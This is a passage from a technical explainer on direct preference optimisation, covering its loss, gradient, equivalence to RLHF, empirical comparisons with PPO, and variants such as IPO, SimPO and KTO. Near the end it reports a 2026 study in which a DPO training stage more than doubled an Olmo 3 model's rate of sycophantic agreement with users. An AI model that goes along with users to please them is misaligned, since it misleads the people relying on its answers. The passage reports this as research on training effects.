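| Rejected | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.1 × ln 0.5 = −0.069 |

The implicit reward gap is 0.11, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(0.11)\approx 52.7\%$. The loss is $-\ln 0.527\approx 0.64$. Before training, when the two models were identical, the gap was zero, the prediction was 50% and the loss was 0.69.

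Zhao rearranges the four probabilities into a change in odds. The reference model made the chosen response half as probable as the rejected one, and the policy makes it 1.5 times as probable. The odds have tripled, and $0.1\times\ln 3$ is again 0.11. If the reference model's odds had also been 1.5, the gap would be zero, because the loss depends only on how much the policy changes the odds.

The prediction has barely moved from 50% even though the odds have tripled. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a prediction of 73% requires the odds to grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. In longer responses, this takes only a small change to each token's probability. If both responses have 100 tokens, it is enough to make each token of the chosen one about 5% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 5% less probable.

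The loss also depends only on how the chosen response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. It would be the same if the chosen response had become half as probable and the rejected one a sixth as probable.

### What each update changes

Training adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which is the opposite of the gradient. Writing $\hat r_\theta$ for the implicit reward, the gradient for one pair is

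$$-\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^{-})-\hat r_\theta(x,y^{+})\big)\;\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)\Big]$$

The bracket gives the direction of the update, which raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected response's. The sigmoid in front sets the update's strength. It equals the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the rejected response is preferred. This weight is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.47 for the pair in the table. It is 0.88 when the rejected response's implicit reward is higher by 2, about seven times the weight of 0.12 when the chosen response's is higher by 2. Reward model training weights pairs in the same way.

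Training can fail without this weight. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without weighting either change. For a Reddit post about a woman who hadn't replied to the poster's messages, the resulting summary began with "girl" and then repeated "when" dozens of times. They attribute the failure to the fact that a log probability can fall without limit. Unweighted training can therefore always improve its objective by making an already improbable response less probable, whatever this does to the rest of the model. In DPO the weight shrinks towards zero as the gap between the two responses widens, so a pair that the policy already orders correctly gradually stops affecting it.

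### From data to a trained model

The full procedure has five stages:

1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the SFT model and have people choose between them, or take an existing dataset of comparisons.
2. Use the SFT model that wrote the responses as the reference model. If it isn't available, fine-tune another model on the chosen responses and use that.
3. Freeze the reference model and make a copy of it, which becomes the policy.
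4. For a batch of pairs, calculate the log probability of each chosen and rejected response under both models, and combine the results into the loss.
5. Update the policy and continue with the next batch.

The extra fine-tuning in the second stage brings the reference model closer to the unknown model that produced the data. Rafailov and colleagues did this for their dialogue experiments, where they had the comparisons but not the original SFT model. They used 64 pairs per batch and a $\beta$ of 0.1 by default, but raised $\beta$ to 0.5 for summaries. They increased the learning rate to one millionth over the first 150 updates. Their code for the loss is a few lines long.

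DPO trains the policy on responses already in the dataset, much as SFT does, so the policy doesn't generate any text during training. DPO needs only two of PPO's four networks, the policy and the reference model. Since neither the dataset nor the reference model changes, a developer can calculate the reference model's probabilities once, before training.

DPO has no value function because its implicit reward already includes a baseline. PPO uses a value function as its baseline because its updates would otherwise be very noisy. Rafailov and colleagues interpret $\beta\log Z(x)$ as this kind of baseline. Some RLHF systems estimate it with a separate network, and others subtract the score of a human-written response, which is a rough estimate from a single sample.

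### The role of β and the reference model

In RLHF, $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference model. In DPO it determines how far the policy has to move to account for a given preference. To predict that raters will choose a response 73% of the time, the policy must multiply the odds by $e^{1/\beta}$:

| β | Required change in the odds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 22,000 times |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times |
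| 1 | 2.7 times |

With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change to the model is thus enough to fit the same choices. Zhao points out that with a small $\beta$, pairs keep influencing the policy during training over a wide range of odds, while a large $\beta$ turns modest changes in the odds into confident predictions and makes training more sensitive to wrong labels. Developers have to find a good value by experiment.

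The DPO loss contains no separate KL penalty. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) call the KL constraint implicit because the reference model enters the loss only through the ratios. They note that the constraint holds at the optimal solution rather than at every point during training. PPO, by contrast, measures the penalty on the policy's own responses throughout training.

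Calculating the implicit reward involves dividing by the reference model's probability for the response, so the reward is undefined if that probability is zero. Raheja and Pochhi add that the reward is poorly calibrated where the probability is very small. Language models give almost every sequence of tokens some probability, but for a long response it can be extremely small.

### A reward for every token

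A language model's log probability for a response is the sum of its log probabilities for the tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum over tokens too:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}$$

For the answer "It is Cyril Ramaphosa", the log ratios in the earlier table were 1.10, −0.29, 0.69 and 0.10. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the four tokens have implicit rewards of 0.110, −0.029, 0.069 and 0.010, which add up to 0.16. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 paper on translating questions into database queries, describes two further uses of implicit rewards. After DPO, developers can use the total as a stand-alone reward function for scoring responses and the single-token rewards in further training.

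It isn't obvious what a single token's score means, because raters judged only whole responses and the original derivation treats a response as one indivisible action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeat the derivation with each token as a separate action. For the best policy, they find that

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^{*}(s_{t+1})-V^{*}(s_t)$$

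where $s_t$ is the text so far, $a_t$ is the next token and $V^{*}$ is the value of continuing from a given point, with the KL penalty included. A token's implicit reward is its own reward plus the improvement in the prospects for the rest of the response. "Cyril" can therefore have a high score before the answer is complete, because it makes a correct answer likely. When the scores are added up, the intermediate values cancel and only the value at the start remains. Both responses to a prompt start from the same point, so this value cancels in a comparison, just as $\beta\log Z(x)$ does.

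### Why the substitution loses no generality

The implicit reward seems more restricted than an ordinary reward. A reward model can give responses A and B both positive scores. But if these are the only two possible responses, no policy can make both more probable than the reference model does, because their probabilities must add up to 1. DPO might therefore be unable to represent some preferences that a reward model could.

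Rafailov and colleagues prove that this restriction excludes no preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt:

$$r(x,y)-r'(x,y)=f(x)$$

Two reward functions are in the same class if they differ only by a function $f(x)$ of the prompt. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, rewards of 1 and 0 are in the same class as rewards of 101 and 100, but not in the same class as 2 and 0. Adding $f(x)$ leaves the predicted choices unchanged because they depend only on the difference between the two rewards. It also leaves the best policy unchanged because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the policy's formula by the same factor, $e^{f(x)/\beta}$.

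The theorem is that if $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every response a positive probability, every class contains a reward function of the form

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

for some policy $\pi$. To find it, take any reward function in the class and subtract its own $\beta\log Z(x)$. The result is still in the class, since the subtracted term depends only on the prompt, and by step 2 it equals the implicit reward of the best policy. With $\beta$ at 2, rewards of 1 and 0 become 0.44 and −0.56, and so do rewards of 101 and 100.

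Each class contains only one such function. For the policy's probabilities to add up to 1, the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all responses must be 1. Adding a nonzero $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies this sum by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so it no longer equals 1. DPO therefore fixes the arbitrary constant for each prompt without changing the predicted choices or the best policy.

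The token-level version has wider equivalence classes of reward functions. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ by $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each partial response. This difference is also a shaping reward, but unlike the points for targets in CoastRunners, it can't change which policy is best. With this kind of shaping, the boat would have earned nothing extra by going in a circle, because the gains and losses cancel when it returns to the same state.

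### The premises behind the equivalence

The theorem concerns only what a policy can represent, so the claim that DPO ends up with the same policy as RLHF needs further assumptions about people, networks and training.

The derivation of DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model (or Plackett–Luce for rankings), with one reward function behind all the choices. The proof of the formula in step 1 also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, but a real network has a fixed number of parameters and can produce only some distributions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO recovers the RLHF policy if some setting of the network's parameters has an implicit reward equal to the true reward. Otherwise, DPO finds the closest implicit reward that the network can represent, with closeness depending on how often each pair appears in the data.

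The derivation also assumes that there are enough comparisons to determine the preferences and that training reaches the minimum of the loss. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) relaxes some of these requirements for a modified method. The network need only represent the best policy approximately, and training can stop slightly short of the minimum. But the analysis still assumes the Bradley–Terry model, and it requires that the best policy the network can represent never predicts a choice with a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

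## Whether direct preference optimisation does as well as RLHF

DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy only under assumptions that no real training run fully meets, so comparing them requires experiments. DPO also takes much less work, so developers may reasonably choose it even if it produces a slightly worse model.

### What the simpler method saves

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on about 61,000 comparisons. The two runs differed as follows:

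| | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 4 | 2 |
| Responses generated during training | About 61,000 | None |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 3 |
| Training time | 3 days, plus about 10 hours for the reward model | 9 hours |

Excluding the reward model, PPO took about eight times as long to train as DPO. The ratio is rough because PPO ran on a larger cluster, and the researchers give only that cluster's size. Generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's three days, so everything else, including all the updates to the policy and the value function, took less than four hours, which is shorter than the DPO run. Raising the batch from 64 prompts to 512 cut a run from 60 hours to 12, because more responses were generated at once, but the model's average benchmark score fell from 61.7 to 61.1.

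DPO also needs less memory. According to Lambert, calculating the reference model's probabilities in advance halves its peak memory use. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, describes a DPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model that used only eight GPUs.

Reinforcement learning has also become less demanding to run. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several newer algorithms that don't use PPO's value function, and verifiable rewards remove the need for a reward model on some tasks. But these algorithms still require generating new responses during training, which is the slow part.

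PPO has more settings to tune than DPO. Ivison and colleagues tried four weights for the KL penalty and several batch sizes, and varied how many times the policy trained on the same responses. Going through the prompts more than once didn't help and sometimes made training collapse. The best penalty weight was 0.05 with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and 0.0325 with a 70-billion-parameter one. For DPO they tried three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates, and ended up using the values that the developers of Zephyr, an earlier model, had suggested.

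DPO still needs tuning, though. Ivison and colleagues chose a $\beta$ of 0.01, a tenth of the default in the original DPO experiments. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports searching over learning rates again for its 70-billion-parameter model. Even so, there is strong evidence that DPO is simpler and takes less compute, but it is harder to establish whether the resulting model is as good.

### The 2023 experiments

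Rafailov and colleagues began with a task where they knew the true reward. A small language model, GPT-2-large, had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the comparisons and supplied the true reward for measuring the results.

The researchers made 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and simpler methods, varying how tightly they kept the policy to the reference model. For DPO they used $\beta$ values from 0.05 to 5, and for PPO they set target KL divergences from 3 to 12. Every 100 updates, they recorded the policy's average reward and its divergence from the reference model. Plotting reward against divergence shows how much reward each method gains at a given divergence. This is a fair comparison because DPO and PPO are both meant to trade off these two quantities.

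DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that used the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model. That version trained directly on the plotted reward, so its shortfall must be a failure of optimisation. Either PPO is hard to run well on this task, or the researchers didn't run it well, although they tried both an off-the-shelf implementation and one they had tuned further.

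For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person, and chose DPO's over the person's 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Both figures are for a temperature of zero, at which the model always picks its most probable next token. At high temperatures, where the choice is more random, PPO's win rate could drop to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. The researchers had hardly tuned $\beta$, so DPO might have done better with more tuning.

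They also asked people to compare summaries from the two methods directly, and DPO's was preferred in 58% of 272 responses. The sampling error for that many responses is about six percentage points either way, so DPO's lead is probably real but could be small.

GPT-4's choice of winner in the same match depended on the prompt. It picked DPO's summary 47% of the time when asked only which summary better covered the important information, so PPO won, but 54% of the time when also asked which was more concise. The researchers used the prompt about concision for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to people's. With either prompt, GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as often as they agreed with each other, but the match was too close for that level of agreement to settle the winner.

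The two policies then summarised news articles, which neither had been trained on. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's 26% of the time. DPO transferred better even though PPO had been trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts.

The dialogue experiment had no working PPO baseline. The researchers trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on a public dataset of 170,000 conversations with an assistant. They tried a public model that others had trained with PPO on the same dataset, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the original Pythia, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO did about as well as best-of-128 sampling or better, and it was the only computationally efficient method whose responses GPT-4 preferred to the chosen responses in the dataset. Best-of-n is a sensible substitute given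 Stiennon and colleagues' results, but it doesn't establish how much reward a good PPO run would have reached on this data.

These experiments are good evidence that DPO works on models of up to 6 billion parameters, but much weaker evidence that it matches RLHF, because the PPO runs may have been poor.

### A better-tuned PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined how much PPO's results depend on its settings. They trained a 34-billion-parameter model to write programs for APPS, a public collection of coding problems, and rewarded it when a program passed the tests. After SFT, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. PPO with batches of 64 lowered this to 18.0%, so an ordinary-looking PPO baseline can do worse than no reinforcement learning.

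Three changes reversed the result. Rescaling the advantages in each batch to a common range brought the figure back to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. In dialogue, the same changes raised the score given by an outside reward model only from 0.706 to 0.718.

Xu and colleagues then compared the tuned PPO with DPO and with iterated DPO, which repeats DPO on new responses from the current model:

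| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, 7B model (reward-model score) | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, 7B model (% safe responses) | 52.1 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Safety, 7B model (helpfulness score) | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS introductory problems, 34B model (% solved) | 38.6 | not tested | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| CodeContest, harder problems, 34B model (% solved) | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

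In dialogue, even the untuned PPO scored well above DPO, so tuning doesn't explain that gap. The difference was smaller when GPT-4 judged the two directly. PPO's response won 42% of the comparisons, DPO's won 30%, and the rest were ties.

DPO's safety results depended on a good deal of preparation. When DPO started from the same model as PPO, only 55.4% of its responses were safe, compared with 99.5% for PPO. DPO reached 95.8% after the researchers fine-tuned the starting model on safe responses and removed every pair in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. When they removed only the pairs with two unsafe responses, DPO scored higher than PPO on helpfulness (+2.46), but only 80.8% of its responses were safe.

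The largest gaps are on code, where test results rather than human judgments determined which program was better. These results therefore measure learning from a nearly perfect signal, which is closer to what developers now call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The DPO model's fall from 15.2% to zero on CodeContest also looks like a failed training run, since the model wrote meaningless fragments of code.

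Xu and colleagues conclude that PPO surpasses the other methods in all cases, which slightly overstates their results. Iterated DPO was marginally safer than PPO, and on APPS a 7-billion-parameter model solved 30.0% of the introductory problems after SFT alone, 29.4% after PPO and 20.9% after iterated DPO.

### The same comparisons, two algorithms

Ivison and colleagues compared the two methods for training general assistants. They started from an SFT model called Tülu 2 and trained it with each method on the same labelled data, repeating this for five datasets. They averaged each model's scores on 11 benchmarks in six categories, from factual knowledge to safety. The SFT model averaged 56.8.

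| Dataset | Source of the preferences | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Nectar | A language model | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| StackExchange | Votes on a question-and-answer site | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Volunteers comparing chatbots | 54.7 | 55.9 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points, a small but statistically significant difference. The paper also reports two different averages, 62.2 and 61.7, for what it describes as the same PPO setup on UltraFeedback, so a half-point difference on a single dataset may be due to chance.

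The differences in some skills were larger than the overall average. PPO's clearest advantage was in coding, where it scored higher on all five datasets, by an average of 2.9 points. It also scored 1.3 points higher in reasoning, perhaps because the PPO models were far more likely to write out their steps. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO reduced the model's safety more than PPO did. On the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other. DPO scored an average of 2.5 points higher in truthfulness.

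The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Moving from the worst dataset in the table to the best raises DPO's score by 6.3 points, nine times the average gain from switching to PPO. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets in total, and the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Training on three of the human-labelled datasets left the model worse than SFT alone. Size was a poor guide to quality, since HelpSteer, with about 9,000 comparisons, did as well as HH-RLHF, with 159,000. Lambert, one of Ivison's co-authors, concludes more generally that the algorithm matters much less than the initial model and the data.

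Unlike DPO, PPO can be improved with a better reward model or with unlabelled prompts. A 70-billion-parameter reward model raised PPO's average on UltraFeedback to 62.8, mostly because the grade-school mathematics score rose from 53% to 58%. When the policy was trained on unlabelled questions from the mathematics benchmark's own training set, with a large reward model scoring its answers, its accuracy reached 62%, compared with 46% after SFT. Unlabelled prompts helped only with a targeted skill, and adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mix did not improve the overall average.

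DPO comes close to PPO in quality but does not quite match it. On UltraFeedback, DPO achieved 78% of PPO's improvement over SFT when PPO used a reward model the same size as the policy, and the proportion was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The evidence that PPO is better is strongest for code. It is weaker for ordinary conversation, because both 2024 comparisons relied on benchmarks, reward models and GPT-4 rather than human judges. Of the three studies, only the original had people compare the two methods directly. They preferred DPO, but the PPO policy may have been weak.

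### DPO in published recipes

Developers of open models adopted DPO quickly. Ivison and colleagues name Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Mixtral-Instruct as early high-performing models trained with it. According to Xu and colleagues, many of the best results on academic benchmarks in early 2024 came from DPO, while commercial products such as ChatGPT and Claude used PPO.

Later recipes use DPO and reinforcement learning one after the other. Tülu 3 used DPO to train on preferences, after SFT and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that all three stages carried over easily to another family of open models. Both recipes come from the Allen Institute for AI, which kept DPO for preferences after its own researchers, including several of Ivison's co-authors, had found PPO slightly better. The 0.7-point gain presumably did not justify eight times the training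 time. The institute instead used reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable answers, which include the coding tasks where PPO had shown its clearest advantage.

The measured benefit of a DPO stage varies by skill. In the UltraFeedback experiment, DPO raised Tülu 2's truthfulness score from 56.6 to 69.3 and its instruction-following score from 44.2 to 52.8, but did not improve its factual knowledge. With Llama 3 as the base model, DPO raised the overall average score by 2.8 points but lowered the reasoning score by 2.4.

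*Olmo 3* (2025) uses the DPO stage differently, to add capabilities that further imitation no longer provides. It follows an idea called delta learning, in which a comparison is useful because of the difference between its two responses, even if neither is impressive. A policy may have nothing left to learn from copying a strong model's answers, but pairing each answer with a much worse one gives the policy a direction in which to improve. According to Lambert, the chosen responses came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. The developers of SmolLM 3, another open model, independently chose the same pairing.

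An earlier result from Ivison and colleagues fits this idea. They built three sets of 10,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, one each with responses from strong, middling and weak models. DPO gave similar average scores with all three (57.3, 58.1 and 57.5), so the quality of the responses themselves made little difference.

A DPO stage can also teach unintended behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model showed sycophantic agreement, or going along with the user, after each stage of training. The rate more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on the delta-learning pairs produced a higher rate than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged. These comparisons are between stages and datasets, not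 algorithms, and a model trained with PPO on the same pairs might have picked up the same habit.

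## When the two methods stop being equivalent

DPO can produce a worse policy than RLHF when its assumptions fail. RLHF has two safeguards that DPO lacks, a separate reward model and a KL penalty measured on the policy's own responses. Researchers have studied these failures individually and proposed variants of DPO to address most of them.

### When one response always wins

If every rater prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry model fits their choices only with an infinite score gap. In DPO the gap is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training changes the odds of A over B, so an infinite gap requires a policy that never produces B, whatever the value of $\beta$. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL term weakens as preferences become more certain and has no effect when they are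 fully certain.

The preference only has to look certain in the data. If 80% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen voters will all choose A about half the time. With one label per pair, every recorded preference is 100%. In practice, a language model can't fit each pair separately, and developers usually stop training long before any probability reaches zero, but the loss keeps pushing probabilities toward zero.

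A reward model trained on the same labels would also end up with infinite scores if trainers didn't regularise it. Christiano and colleagues did this by assuming that raters sometimes choose at random. Regularisation keeps the scores finite, so the KL penalty can still outweigh them. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting protects RLHF, and that DPO lacks the protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

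Their alternative starts from a more general objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of responses that $y$ is compared with, and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, choosing the log odds, $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, gives the same best policy as RLHF and DPO. Log odds have no upper limit, and they make an improvement from 99% to 99.6% count about as much as one from 50% to 73%. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the probability itself, $\Psi(q)=q$, which can't exceed 1.

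In IPO, a response's reward is therefore its average chance of winning. Suppose the comparisons involve only A and B, in equal numbers, and a share $p$ of raters prefer A. The average chances of winning differ by $p-0.5$, so the best policy changes the log odds by $(p-0.5)/\beta$. With $\beta$ at 1, the two methods multiply the odds of A against B by these factors:

| Raters who prefer A | DPO | IPO |
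|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.11 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.35 |
| 99% | 99 | 1.63 |
| 100% | No limit | 1.65 |

Like DPO, IPO can train on recorded comparisons without a reward model. Its loss for one pair is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

When $\beta$ is 0.1, the target is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. If the policy overshoots the target, the loss rises and pushes it back, whereas DPO can always reduce its loss by widening the gap. When 80% of the labels favour A and 20% favour B, the average squared error is smallest at 3, which equals $(0.8-0.5)/0.1$.

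A fixed target has its own drawback. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can reach zero loss on a pair while the policy still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response. With the target at 5, this happens whenever the reference model makes the rejected response more than 148 times as probable as the chosen one. For two responses of 100 tokens, an average difference of about 5% in the probability of each token is enough.

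The result also depends on which responses raters compared, an effect that *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses. Suppose that, of three responses, A beats B 60% of the time and C 70% of the time, while B always beats C. A has the higher average win rate if most comparisons are against B, but B has the higher one if most are against C. These preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, which would require A to beat C almost always.

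The evidence for IPO is mixed. Azar and colleagues tested it against DPO only on small artificial problems. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with each method. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chat quality, the length-adjusted win rate was 14.4% with IPO and 18.2% with DPO.

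### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Since the DPO loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, it can fall while both probabilities fall. With $\beta$ at 0.1, take a pair that starts with equal probabilities:

| Response | Before | After | Ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 | −0.069 |
| Rejected | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.05 | −0.300 |

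The implicit reward gap grows from 0 to 0.23 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58, even though the policy now produces the chosen response half as often as before. The loss would be the same if the policy had doubled the chosen response's probability to 0.04 and cut the rejected one's to 0.004. Together, the two responses have lost 0.029 of probability to responses outside the pair, and this pair's loss doesn't depend on how good those responses are.

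IPO has the same weakness. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss keeps the ratio of the two responses' probabilities close to the reference model's ratio, but doesn't keep either probability close to its value under the reference model.

The effect also occurs in real training. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* reports that Tajwar and colleagues (2024) observed it in experiments, and that other researchers, who call it likelihood displacement, showed that a single DPO update can cause it. Two responses that share most of their wording also share most of what determines their probabilities, so an update that lowers the probability of one can easily lower that of the other.

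Some decline is normal, however. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, note that developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. The chosen responses are then roughly typical of what the reference model produces, so their average log ratio is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

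This average therefore starts at zero and has to fall as the policy moves away. In the earlier example, where the policy moves from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to −0.511.

Rafailov and colleagues also examined whether the decline does harm. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and compared the drop in the chosen summaries' log probability with the quality of the models' own summaries. Quality improved at first as the probabilities fell, then got worse as they fell further. A falling probability therefore doesn't by itself mean that training has failed, but a large fall is a reason to check the policy's outputs.

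### Methods that drop the reference model or the pairs

Some variants change what the training needs. Raheja and Pochhi describe three of the best known:

- **Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO)** drops both the reference model and the separate SFT stage. Its loss adds a term comparing the odds of the two responses to the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response. The SFT loss depends on the chosen response's own probability. When that probability falls from 0.02 to 0.01, as in the table above, the SFT loss rises by 0.69.
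- **Simple preference optimisation (SimPO)** drops only the reference model. It scores a response by its average log probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$, and requires the chosen response to lead by a margin $\gamma$. Averaging is meant to counter a bias towards long answers.
- **Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO)** drops the pairs. It needs only a label of good or bad for each response, so it can use data such as a thumbs-up from a user who saw a single answer. Its losses for good and bad responses are asymmetric, following the finding in psychology that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

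The SimPO loss for one pair, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^{+}|}\log\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^{-}|}\log\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

A 100-token response with a log probability of −150 averages −1.5 per token. A 20-token response with a log probability of −40 averages −2, so SimPO scores the shorter response lower even though it is far more probable as a whole.

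Dropping the reference model saves memory and avoids trouble with pairs that the reference model ranks badly. But the derivation of DPO then no longer applies, because it relies on the reference model for the KL constraint. The SimPO loss doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point, so the developer has to limit the movement by other means, such as a low learning rate.

### When the policy can't represent the reward

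When the policy can't represent the true reward, DPO fits the closest reward the policy can express. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator* shows that this can give very poor results even with unlimited, correctly labelled data.

The paper's example has one prompt, three responses (A, B and C) and a policy with a single adjustable number $\theta$. The probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising A's probability relative to C's therefore lowers B's. The true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, so B is best, but nearly all the comparisons are between A and C.

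Raters prefer A to C, with a reward gap of 1. DPO has to explain this with $\theta$, since it has nothing else to adjust, and it sets $\theta$ to about $1/\beta$. This raises A and lowers B. RLHF can learn the three rewards separately, provided there are at least some comparisons with B, and then choose the best $\theta$ for those rewards. With $\beta$ at 2, the results are:

| Response | True reward | Reference model | DPO | RLHF |
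|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| B | 3 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.88 | 2.13 |

DPO makes the best response the least likely and performs worse than the model it started from. RLHF with the correct reward can't end up worse than its starting model, because it always has the option of leaving the policy unchanged, which incurs no KL penalty.

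More data of the same kind would not help, because the policy here cannot represent the reward, and the choice of pairs therefore changes the answer DPO converges to. If most comparisons had been between A and B, DPO would have moved $\theta$ in the right direction. When the policy can represent the reward, the choice of pairs mainly determines how many labels DPO needs, which is the problem Han and colleagues study.

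RLHF's advantage depends on having a good reward model. If the reward model is too simple to represent what raters want but the policy is flexible enough, RLHF optimises the wrong target, while DPO can still find the right policy. If the reward model and the policy are both too limited, either method could do better. These toy examples can't show which problem is more common in practice.

The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds extra variables to the implicit rewards during training. These variables can represent the parts of the reward that the policy can't express. In the example, they can account for A beating C, so $\theta$ can favour B. The researchers report that language models trained with AuxDPO consistently matched held-out human preferences better than those trained with DPO.

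It is unclear how much of DPO's shortfall in practice comes from this problem. A language model has billions of parameters rather than one, though still far fewer than there are possible responses. The theory is also most accurate when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the reference model, but developers often set $\beta$ to 0.1 or less.

### Responses that the data don't cover

DPO learns only from responses in its dataset, but the trained policy will produce others. Rafailov and colleagues show that the data may do little to constrain the probability of those other responses. Suppose one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. If the reference model treats A and B alike, every policy that gives them equal probability minimises the DPO loss. This includes a policy that gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and one that gives nearly all the probability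 to C.

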